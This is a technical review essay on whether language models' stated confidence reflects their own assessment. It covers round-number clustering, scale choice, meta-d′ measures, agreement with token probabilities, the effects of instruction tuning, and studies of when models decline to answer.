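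A model that keeps stating 95 or 100 isn't necessarily doing so out of habit. It may overrate its knowledge on nearly every question and report that self-assessment accurately. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) present some evidence against this explanation. They asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence as a percentage on 3,000 questions each, and 13,121 of the 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. They also let the models answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p-2(1-p)=3p-2$ points on average, so passing is the better choice only when $p$ is below two thirds. The models nevertheless passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more. They may just be bad at applying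 the scoring rule, but the percentages and the decisions can't both have followed a single steady estimate.

### Unfamiliar scales

Changing the scale is another way to separate habit from self-assessment. A model that converts an estimate to whatever scale the prompt specifies should be able to use an unusual one. On a scale from 0 to 73, for example, it should give 73 when it is certain and about 69 when it is 95% sure.

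Dai and Wang tried a scale from 0 to 73, on which only 15 of the 74 numbers are multiples of five. Between 71% and 83% of each model's replies were multiples of five, compared with 89% to 97% on the usual scale, so the models adapted a little but mostly stuck to round numbers. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share was still 58% to 68%, and between 9% and 21% of replies were well outside the permitted range. A reply outside the range is strong evidence of habit, because no probability converts to such a number. The round numbers are weaker evidence, because a person who feels 95% sure might also say 70 out of 73 as an imprecise report of what they think.

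One of the odd ranges, 0 to 97, was nearly the same as the usual scale. Dai and Wang counted at most 1.2% of any model's replies as outside it. But they didn't count replies that missed the range by less than 5% of its width, which is 4.85 points here. A reply of 100 misses by 3, so we can't tell from this count whether the models stopped saying 100.

They also kept the top of the scale at 100 and raised the bottom to 20, 40 and then 60, telling the model each time that the lowest number meant no confidence. With a minimum of 60, the replies stayed near 100. A model that converted its confidence properly could also answer near 100, since 95% confidence becomes 98 on this scale, so the spread of the numbers is more informative. On the usual scale, the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's numbers covered 12.4 points. Proper conversion would shrink this to 5 points, and ignoring the new minimum would leave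 it at 12.4. The actual spread was 2.9 points. For Qwen3-30B, the spread fell from 7.8 points to 1.2, when proper conversion would have given 3.1. So the models didn't give low enough numbers to their less certain answers, but they weren't simply repeating their old numbers.

Token probabilities show the same preference for round numbers. When Llama 4 Maverick is about to state a number on the usual scale, multiples of five hold 92% of the probability on the leading candidates. For Qwen3-235B, the figure is 94%. The clustering therefore isn't just an effect of always picking the most probable token. Dai and Wang attribute it to how often particular numbers occur in the training text, but they didn't measure those frequencies.

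A general bias toward round numbers can't be the whole explanation. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed the probabilities that open models assign to each number when asked for a random one. Instruction-tuned models gave multiples of ten at most 12% of the probability they would have if all numbers were equally likely, while base models mostly gave them about as much as if they were. But when models without web search suggest how to divide up an investment portfolio, 89% to 100% of their percentages are multiples of five, according to *One Size Fits None* (2026). My best guess is that models imitate human conventions, since people round their estimates but think of 17 as more random than 20.

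### Does a scale from 0 to 20 work better?

Dai and Wang's main recommendation is to ask for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20. They base it on meta-d′, a measure from psychology, but it isn't clear that their version measures the same thing.

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain the original. It needs a task with two possible responses, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The first step is to measure how well someone tells the two apart:

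$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

When someone labels reviews as positive or negative, their hit rate is how often they say "positive" to positive reviews, and their false-alarm rate is how often they say it to negative ones. Their $d'$ is $z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$, where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a $d'$ of about 2.

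Participants also rate their confidence in each decision. Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce equally informative confidence ratings. If $d'$ is 2 and meta-$d'$ is 1.4, the ratio meta-$d'$/$d'$ is 0.7, so the ratings lost 30% of the evidence available for the decision. Because $d'$ is calculated from the decisions and meta-$d'$ from the confidence ratings, the ratio adjusts for how well a person did on the task. AUROC doesn't make this adjustment, so it tends to be higher on easier tasks even if a person's insight into their own decisions is the same.

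In Dai and Wang's formulas, both quantities come from the confidence ratings:

$$d'=z\bigl(P(c>t_1\mid\text{right})\bigr)-z\bigl(P(c>t_1\mid\text{wrong})\bigr)$$

$$\text{meta-}d'=z\bigl(P(c>t_2\mid\text{right})\bigr)-z\bigl(P(c>t_2\mid\text{wrong})\bigr)$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence, converted to run from 0 to 1. The cut-off $t_1$ is what they call the model's own decision criterion, and $t_2$ is 0.9 or 0.95. Suppose $c$ is above 0.9 on 80% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and above 0.95 on 40% of its right answers and 12% of its wrong ones. With $t_1 = 0.9$ and $t_2 = 0.95$, $d'$ is 1.09, meta-d′ is 0.92 and the ratio is 0.84. The ratio only compares the same confidence numbers at two cut-offs, so the 16% shortfall does not show a loss of evidence. If the cut-offs were equal, the ratio would be exactly 1, however poor the confidence was.

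Fleming and Lau call the second quantity "type 2 d′" and warn that a person's general level of confidence distorts it. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) calculated the ratio from token probabilities on open-ended questions, but dropped it in a later version for much the same reason. Both halves of the ratio came from one table of confidence against correctness, which kept it near 1. Dai and Wang also cite the standard fitting procedure, so their code may do more than their formulas show. But MMLU has four options and GSM8K has open answers, so neither involves the two-way decision that the standard $d'$ requires. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested only two-choice tasks because most measures of this kind apply only to them.

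Dividing meta-d′ by $d'$ seems to adjust very little for ability, because the published ratio is close to meta-d′ divided by 2 for all six models. Dividing each model's meta-d′ by its ratio gives a $d'$ between 1.92 and 2.01, although the models' accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%. A measure of ability should vary more than that.

With that in mind, these are the average ratios for the six models plus an older one, Llama 3 8B:

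| Scale | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 |

All seven models scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale, and the six main models also had lower ECEs. The 0–20 scale excludes habitual answers such as 95, and the share of GPT-5.2's ratings on MMLU that were multiples of five fell from 94% to 61%. If the improvement is real, it suggests that the models can assess themselves more finely than their usual numbers show. A 0–5 scale would then be too coarse to express the differences.

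However, the cut-offs coincide with the numbers the models give most often. Replies of 90 out of 100 and 18 out of 20 count as low confidence because they are not above 0.9, whereas 19 out of 20 counts as high. If a model that usually gives 90 on one scale usually gives 19 on the other, a large share of its replies changes category, and the score can change even if the order of the answers by confidence doesn't. The same problem affects the experiment with a minimum of 60, where GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69. A reply of 95 counts as 0.95 on the usual scale but as 0.875 on the new one, below both cut-offs. An AUROC for each scale would avoid this problem, but Dai and Wang report AUROC only for 0–100. For now, I would treat the advantage of 0–20 as a reasonable hypothesis.

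Meta-d′ can work for language models when the task suits it. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks, including judging film reviews, with at least 10,000 trials for each model and task. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The ratios of meta-d′ to d′ ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings kept most, but not all, of the evidence behind the decisions. Although Mistral's model used essentially only two of the five ratings, its ratios were above 0.5 on every task.

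### How much can a few numbers express?

Confidence scores that cluster around a few numbers can still separate right answers from wrong ones. Even a model that uses only two numbers gets a perfect AUROC if it gives the higher one to every right answer and the lower one to every wrong answer. Dai and Wang report AUROCs from 0.74 for Qwen3-30B to 0.88 for GPT-5.2 and conclude that even clustered numbers preserve a coarse ranking.

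Some of these AUROCs are too high to be consistent with the models' other results. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about as often when it replied 100 as it was overall, and no reply can rank above 100. Even if its lower numbers perfectly separated the remaining right answers from the wrong ones, its AUROC could not be much above 0.6, but the published figure is 0.79. The same calculation puts Qwen3-30B's AUROC below about 0.7, but the published figure is 0.74. The general point about ranking still holds, but it needs evidence from other sources.

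In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B classify film reviews, shopping results and questions by topic, and state a confidence from 0 to 100 each time. On SST-2, a set of 872 short film-review texts, it used only eight numbers (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98) and said 95 more than half the time. On each of the other three datasets, it used 11 or 12. Its average AUROC was 0.66, so its stated confidence carried some information about correctness, though not much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's confidence scores clustered just as heavily, and its average AUROC was 0.69. Turning on reasoning didn't remove the clustering in either model.

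Changing the scale to 0–9 made almost no difference to how well confidence picked out answers to reject. This fits Dai and Wang's results, in which 0–10 did about as well as 0–100. Merdjanovska and colleagues did not try 0–20.

When a model gives so few different confidence numbers, users can't finely adjust how many labels to reject. Suppose a company wants Qwen3-32B's labels on SST-2 to be at least 98% accurate and plans to reject those with the lowest confidence. Rejecting 23.6% of the labels brings accuracy to only 97.9%, and the next available cut-off rejects 39.7% because so many labels share the same number.

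The model's token probabilities offer a way around this, since they also cover the digits that it didn't print. Merdjanovska and colleagues use them to calculate a weighted average:

$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(\text{tens digit}=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(\text{units digit}=d)$$

Suppose the model prints 95 for two answers. For the first, it gives the tens digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the units digit an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. The weighted confidence is 87 + 4 = 91. For the second, the chances of the same digits are 95% and 5% for the tens and 90% and 10% for the units, so the weighted confidence is 89.5 + 4.5 = 94, even though the model printed the same number.

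The formula is an approximation, because the probabilities for the units digit apply only to the tens digit that the model printed. It also can't represent 100, which is the usual number for some models. Finally, it requires token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

On SST-2, the weighting increased the number of different values from eight to 630, and the company in the example would need to reject only 28.1% of the labels. But across the four datasets, the average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. Asking four times at temperature 1 and averaging the stated numbers did slightly better, at 0.678. The default number therefore obscures some real differences in the model's confidence, but most of the extra detail from the weighting has little to do with whether the answer is right.

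## Does stated confidence agree with the model's internal probabilities?

If a model's stated confidence reflects its own assessment, it should rise and fall with some internal signal, such as the token probability of its answer. This test differs from calibration because the internal signal can be wrong. A model might state 95% confidence in answers with a token probability of 0.95 but get only 60% of them right. If it stated 60% instead, it would be perfectly calibrated on those answers, but its stated confidence would be 35 points below the token probability.

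### Thirty models compared on ten tasks

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated and internal confidence in 16 base models and 14 instruction-tuned ones from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight of the ten tasks had fixed options, and the researchers used at most 200 questions from each. The models picked an option and stated their confidence from 0 to 10. Internal confidence was the token probability of the chosen option divided by the total for all the options.

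The researchers used three measures to answer separate questions. Correlation shows whether stated confidence and internal probability rise and fall together, distance shows whether they are close in size, and expected calibration error (ECE) shows whether stated confidence matches accuracy. Across individual answers, the average correlation was only 0.135, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. At that level, either signal accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. But the correlation varied widely, and for Qwen2.5-14B alone it ranged from −0.09 on one task to 0.82 on another.

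| Measure | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between averages for each task, model and prompt | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Correlation across individual answers | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between the signals (0–1 scale) | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The two correlations in the table can differ because one compares task averages and the other compares individual answers. A tuned model might state an average confidence of 9 out of 10 on every task even as its average token probability varies, so the averages would show no correlation. Within each task, it could still give 8 to answers with lower token probability and 10 to those with higher. The correlation across individual answers is more useful for deciding which answers to check. When Zhang and colleagues pooled base and tuned models, the correlation between averages rose to 0.48,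 but much of that arises because tuned models have both higher stated confidence and higher token probabilities.

Tuned models' slightly higher correlation across individual answers could be due to chance (p = 0.054), but their worse ECE almost certainly isn't. Their token probabilities also matched accuracy poorly, with an ECE of 0.286 compared with about 0.13 for base models, so even stated confidence that matched those probabilities exactly would be badly calibrated.

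The two groups saw different prompts, which somewhat complicates the comparison. Base models got two solved examples with middling confidence scores, such as 5 and 6, while tuned models got written instructions and a sample score of 2. Zhang and colleagues found that very high sample scores raise the scores a model states, but the tuned models still tended to state higher scores than the base models, even though their sample score was lower.

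There is also weak evidence that the signals agree better on easier tasks. The trend across the eight tasks was statistically reliable only after the researchers left out the task in which models pick the funniest misspelling of a name. Accuracy on that task was fairly low but the two signals agreed unusually well, so they can agree even when the model is often wrong.

### How bunching hides a relation

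A low correlation doesn't prove that a model's stated confidence is unrelated to its internal probabilities, because both can cluster near the top of their scales. Tuned models' token probabilities averaged 0.875 and were often close to 1, and most of their stated confidence values were high too.

A model's stated confidence can correlate weakly with its token probability even when the model bases it on nothing else. Suppose the token probabilities range evenly from 0.5 to 1. If the model says 8 when the probability is below 0.75 and 9 when it is above, the correlation is 0.87. If it says 8 only below 0.51, it gives a 9 to 98% of its answers and the correlation drops to 0.24. A 9 could then mean any probability from 0.51 to 1. Zhang and colleagues call stated confidence a "lossy channel" because it discards information in this way.

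Changes between model versions fit this account. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the standard deviation of the 14-billion-parameter base model's stated scores fell from 1.23 to 0.71, and the average correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.22. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the standard deviation of the 8-billion-parameter base model's scores rose from 1.16 to 1.32, and the correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.13. Across 363 combinations of task, model and prompt, more widely spread scores went with higher correlations, but also with larger distances from the token probabilities. These are only associations, and spreading the scores out at random wouldn't raise the correlation.

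Stated confidence can be useful even when it loses some information. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from the small model GPT-4.1 nano and took a vote. Weighting each vote by its stated confidence, from 0 to 10, raised accuracy from 73% to 78%. With only three confidence levels, accuracy reached 75%. This was one small experiment on one model, but it suggests that the finer scale carried extra information.

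The wording of the prompt can also change a model's stated confidence without improving its agreement with the model's internal probabilities. One experiment added short remarks before the tasks for three models. Some told the model that its last answer was perfect or full of mistakes, and others were irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster.

| Added text | Average stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
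|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to match the final-layer probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Praise raised stated confidence most, but criticism and nonsense also raised it, so roughly half of the effect of praise may come from adding any text at all. The increases were small, at most 0.4 points, but the correlation between stated confidence and internal probabilities fell by a third to a half. Asking the model to match its internal probabilities did not significantly change stated confidence or the correlation. A model may be unable to follow this instruction because its input doesn't include its own output probabilities.

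### Uncertainty over meanings

In open-ended answers, token probability depends on wording. *Semantic entropy* avoids this problem by measuring how much a model's answers differ in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the method, which samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups from the total probability of each.

Suppose a model is equally likely to answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris", "Paris, France", "The capital is Paris" or "Rome". The entropy over these five strings is 2.32 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning gives Paris 80% and Rome 20%, which lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits because most of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing.

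In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used semantic entropy to detect arbitrary wrong answers, which they call confabulations. Like other consistency measures, it misses wrong answers that the model repeats every time, but this matters less when testing whether stated confidence agrees with internal probabilities than when testing whether answers are accurate.

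Zhang and colleagues used a variant of semantic entropy for their two open-ended tasks, with five sampled answers per question. They published results for ten pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama and Mistral families. On TriviaQA, the correlation between stated confidence and low entropy averaged 0.19 for the base models and 0.40 for the tuned ones. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, the averages were −0.03 and 0.08. So on trivia, tuned models' stated confidence can follow the consistency of their answers moderately well, with a correlation above the overall 0.135.

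The prompts may have put the base models at a disadvantage, because they contained examples with randomly chosen confidence scores. A base model continues the pattern in its prompt, so if the example scores are unrelated to the answers, the model's own scores would be expected to be unrelated too.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence varies among sampled answers to the same question, even when those answers mean the same thing.

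### What instruction tuning does

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early and influential example of how tuning can affect calibration. On a subset of MMLU, the probabilities the base model assigned to the answer letters closely matched its accuracy. After further training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, calibration was significantly worse.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on what each kind of training rewards. A base model learns by minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Consider questions with two possible answers, where the model gives its favourite a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is

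$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3=0.696$$

Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673, so training on this loss pushes the probability towards the model's true accuracy. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each right answer pushes the probability towards 1, even though the accuracy is still 60%. If the model gives its top answer 60% of the time and the other answer 40% of the time, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, compared with 0.60 if it always gives its top answer.

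The argument extends to meanings if the model can predict the likely meanings of its answer before it starts writing. Nakkiran and colleagues prove part of this and support the rest with over 650 experiments, drawing 50 answers per question. Base models that answered directly, including small ones, were nearly always well calibrated over meanings. Many tuned models were overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics were underconfident, as one might expect if they couldn't predict their answer in advance.

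The type of tuning also mattered. In one family built on Mistral 7B, a version trained only to imitate sample replies stayed fairly well calibrated. Its successor, trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, was much less well calibrated. The theory predicts this difference, because imitation uses the same kind of loss as the original training.

None of this guarantees that a model's stated confidence is good. A base model learns to write "90%" where similar text would contain it, and that number need not reflect the model's own chance of being right. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) measured both stated confidence and internal probabilities in three pairs of base and tuned models, using the multiple-choice tests ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Each cell below gives the base model's figure, then the tuned model's, in percent.

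| Model and test | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Token-probability ECE | Stated-confidence ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.6 → 81.6 | 49.6 → 60.4 | 6.9 → 11.3 | 35.3 → 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 71.8 → 71.7 | 59.8 → 68.7 | 4.4 → 21.3 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 85.2 → 82.5 | 27.4 → 39.0 | 1.6 → 12.7 | 59.1 → 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.1 → 83.4 | 76.6 → 93.8 | 8.4 → 10.2 | 10.8 → 11.9 |
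| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 59.6 → 59.7 | 84.9 → 91.5 | 1.2 → 22.3 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 57.4 → 69.2 | 47.9 → 92.2 | 5.1 → 15.2 | 24.9 → 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2 → 82.2 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 8.0 → 8.5 | 33.0 → 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 16.6 → 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 70.8 → 75.9 | 46.8 → 91.1 | 7.7 → 11.5 | 24.0 → 15.9 |

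Stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons, usually by far more than accuracy. The ECE of the token probabilities got worse every time, but the ECE of stated confidence improved in six cases. Llama's results show why stated ECE can improve. On ARC-Easy, the base model stated 49% and was right 82% of the time, so raising the number to 90% brought it much closer to accuracy. On MMLU, almost the same rise took stated confidence from 16 points below accuracy to 23 points above it. The improvement on ARC-Easy therefore isn't good evidence that the model learned to report what it knows. Raising stated confidence does more harm on tasks where models are less accurate, which also helps reconcile this study with Zhang and colleagues' finding that stated ECE got worse after tuning.

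### Are stated numbers better than token probabilities?

If tuning damages token probabilities, asking a model for its confidence might work better than reading those probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that it often did. The study tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and a tuned Llama 2 on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for its estimated answer probabilities, and GPT-4's figures were 0.024 and 0.078. Asking for several candidate answers, each with a probability, often improved calibration further.

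Tian and colleagues estimated the models' probabilities from ten sampled answers, because most of the companies didn't provide token probabilities. If seven of the ten agreed, the estimate was 70%. They were therefore comparing stated confidence with the consistency of the models' answers. Stated confidence also had less of an advantage in ranking answers. They measured this by how accurate the remaining answers are as the least confident ones are removed, on a scale where 1 is best. On TriviaQA, GPT-4 scored 0.937 with stated confidence and 0.950 with samples, and Claude 1 scored 0.839 and 0.915. Much of the benefit of asking models for their confidence came from getting numbers that were closer overall to their actual accuracy.

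Proskurina and colleagues got the opposite result, with token probabilities at least as well calibrated as stated confidence in every tuned model. Differences in methods and models could explain this. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show how much the method matters. Across five tuned models and four sets of questions, they kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed. They changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability.

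When that text was just the question, the token score averaged 0.149 and had an AUROC of 0.568. When it was the full prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a short guess and a probability, the token score averaged 0.732 and had an AUROC of 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both versions, which was higher than the token score's only when the text was just the question.

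Changing the prompt shifted the AUROC gap between the two signals by 0.189 on average, more than the gap's average size with the bare question (0.145). The ECE gap shifted by 0.287 on average, slightly less than its average size with the bare question (0.304). Under each measure, the better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, counting only reversals too large to be sampling noise.

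Most of the shift came from the instruction to give only a short guess, and the request for a probability barely affected the ranking. This is probably because a bare question can be followed by many replies, including full sentences, so a one-word answer gets a low probability even when every likely reply gives the same answer. Results on multiple-choice questions support this explanation. When the models answered with a letter and both prompts included that instruction, switching prompts changed the AUROC gap by only 0.043 on average and never changed which signal was better.

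This objection is a serious problem for any claim that one signal is better in general. It applies less to the low correlations that Zhang and colleagues found on their eight fixed-option tasks, because they measured the probabilities of option tokens in the same prompt that asked for confidence. When they repeated those tasks without asking for confidence, accuracy didn't change, and the token probabilities changed slightly in base models and not significantly in tuned ones. Dharshan Kumaran's study of when models decline to answer also separates the two signals.

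Kim and Kang found that stated confidence is also sensitive to wording. They inserted answers into the model's reply and had the model supply only the probability. Replacing a correct trivia answer with a more standard form of it raised confidence by 11 points on average, while replacing a plausible wrong answer with the right one raised it by only 6. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared a model's own answers with the same answers attributed to a user and found that confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer.

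### Do hedging words reflect internal uncertainty?

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether words like "probably" match internal uncertainty in 16 models on ten datasets. They split each reply into separate claims, and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated how decisively the reply expressed each one, from 0 to 1. They then sampled 20 more replies and measured how consistently these supported the claim. The score for a reply with $N$ claims is

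$$F=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{decisiveness}_n-\text{consistency}_n\bigr|$$

Suppose a reply says that Obama is an American politician, "possibly born in 1961". If the first claim has a decisiveness of 1 and a consistency of 1, and the second has a decisiveness of 0.5 and a consistency of 0.9, the score is 1 − (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8. The researchers then averaged the scores so that every level of consistency counted equally.

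When not asked to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. A model that states everything as plain fact would score 0.5, because its decisiveness is always 1 and consistency averages 0.5. This fits Liu and colleagues' observation that replies were often fully decisive even when the samples disagreed. With the best of four simple requests for each dataset, the averages rose to 0.50–0.62.

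Those gains may not mean that the models hedged in the right places. If every level of consistency counts equally, a model that worded every claim with a decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75, higher than any of these averages, even though its hedging would contain no information. The correlations between average decisiveness and average consistency were weak for most models. If a score rises while this correlation stays near zero, the model may only be hedging more overall.

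Liu and colleagues then wrote prompts that tell a model to reflect on its confidence before choosing its words. The prompts improved the score by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting replies to those from a simple request in 83% of comparisons. The judges' preferences are helpful because they don't rely on the score's formula, but they can't show that the model used an internal signal.

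The researchers also report that two methods designed to align confidence with accuracy sharply reduced the score, to between 0.10 and 0.29. If every level of consistency counts equally, even the worst possible wording scores 0.25, so most of these results must reflect missing levels or some other difference in the calculation. Still, aligning confidence with accuracy can conflict with aligning it with consistency when a model is consistently wrong.

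## Does stated confidence predict whether the model will stand by its answer?

A model that doubts an answer should be more willing to take it back. If its stated confidence reflects its own assessment, that confidence should predict which answers it will stand by, whether they are right or wrong. As noted earlier, this test is imperfect because withholding an answer can also reflect general caution.

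Dharshan Kumaran's June 2026 study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, is the most direct test of this kind. Its design comes from experiments in which a rodent judges which odour dominates a mixture, then either waits for a reward or gives up and starts a new trial. An animal that gives up early presumably doubts its choice. Unlike rodents, language models can also rate their confidence, so Kumaran could compare a model's rating with its later decision.

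### Answer, rate, then commit or abstain

Four models answered without reasoning first: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B. Their questions came from MMLU-Pro and from SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that Kumaran used in a version with four options. The experiment then had three steps:

1. The model picks an option.
2. In a separate request, it sees the question and its answer, and rates how likely the answer is to be right. It uses either the ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or a number from 0 to 100.
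3. In another request, it sees the question and answer again, but not its rating. It chooses whether to give the answer to a fictitious user or to abstain, which counts as "I don't know". The prompt urges caution and warns that some questions have no correct option.

The first two requests don't mention abstaining, so the model can't adjust its rating to fit its later decision. Kumaran also recorded the token probability of the chosen option and used separate questions to rescale it so that it matched accuracy more closely.

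Each signal then gets two AUROCs on the same answers. One is the usual AUROC for correctness. The other, for abstention, is the chance that an answer the model commits to has higher confidence than one it withholds. The difference is the decision-truth gap:

$$\Delta_{DT}=\text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

A positive gap means that the signal predicts the model's decision better than it predicts whether the answer is right. With four models and two sets of questions, there are eight gaps for each signal:

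| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Decision-truth gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten classes | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0–100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

(The median for the 0–100 scale leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where it almost always said 100.)

Stated confidence predicted correctness poorly, but it predicted what the model would do next noticeably better. Token probability predicted both about equally well. When Kumaran combined token probability with two stated confidence ratings to predict correctness, token probability alone accounted for 42 to 87% of what the three signals could explain, and the stated ratings typically added about 2%. For abstention, the more useful rating alone typically accounted for about a third of what the signals could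 explain.

Every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Overall abstention rates ranged from 6% to 83% across models.

### Could an ordinary estimate of correctness produce the gap?

The main objection is that a gap would appear even if stated confidence were nothing more than a perfectly calibrated estimate of correctness. Suppose a model states 90% for 100 answers and gets 90 of them right, then states 50% for another 100 and gets 50 right. It withholds every answer below 70%. Its stated confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but the AUROC for correctness is only 0.74, because some answers at 90% are wrong and half of those at 50% are right. The gap is 0.26, as large as any that Kumaran found.

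Kumaran raises this objection and tries to answer it by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability predicts. The method fits a straight line that predicts a model's stated confidence from its token probability, then keeps the remainder. If the line predicts 80% and the stated confidence is 95%, the remainder is +15 points. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor abstention.

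For the ten-class ratings, the part of stated confidence left after removing token probability predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The reverse calculation, which removes stated confidence from token probability, left a remainder that predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component tied to the decision.

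This test is weaker than it looks, because noise can affect the decision too. In Kumaran's own description of the rival account, the model abstains when its noisy confidence falls below a threshold, so the noise would help determine which answers it withholds. For example, a hypothetical model has strong evidence for 200 answers and weak evidence for another 200, and its token probabilities reflect this exactly. Its self-assessment is right on average but varies randomly, so it rates the strong answers 9 or 7 out of 10 and the weak ones 7 or 5. It withholds every answer it rates 5.

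Removing the evidence from these ratings leaves only the random slips. All 100 withheld answers have a downward slip, compared with 100 of the 300 that the model gives. The slips therefore predict abstention with an AUROC of 0.83, but correctness with an AUROC of 0.50. Kumaran found the same pattern. Here it comes from a model with one fallible estimate of its own correctness, which determines both its stated confidence and whether it abstains.

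Random slips don't explain everything. In several of the eight combinations, the remainder was slightly lower for right answers than for wrong ones. Kumaran takes this as evidence against the rival account, but a model that assesses itself badly could produce the same pattern by systematically underestimating its accuracy on a kind of question it usually gets right.

Similar prompts may also create some of the connection between a model's stated confidence and its decision to commit to an answer. The model reads the same question and the same "previous answer" in both cases, whereas its token probability comes from a different prompt, in which it has yet to answer. Kim and Kang's experiments showed how much such differences can matter. A fairer comparison would also measure P(True) in the later prompt, to see whether any probability measured there would predict the decision as well as stated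 confidence does.

So the test shows that stated confidence contains information beyond the answer's token probability, but it doesn't distinguish a separate readiness to commit to an answer from errors in the model's estimate of its own knowledge.

### Reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 235B with reasoning switched on. He also added hard questions from SuperGPQA, an expert-level multiple-choice test, and open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 94% across the 16 combinations of model and question set. The decision-truth gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of them, with a median of +0.16.

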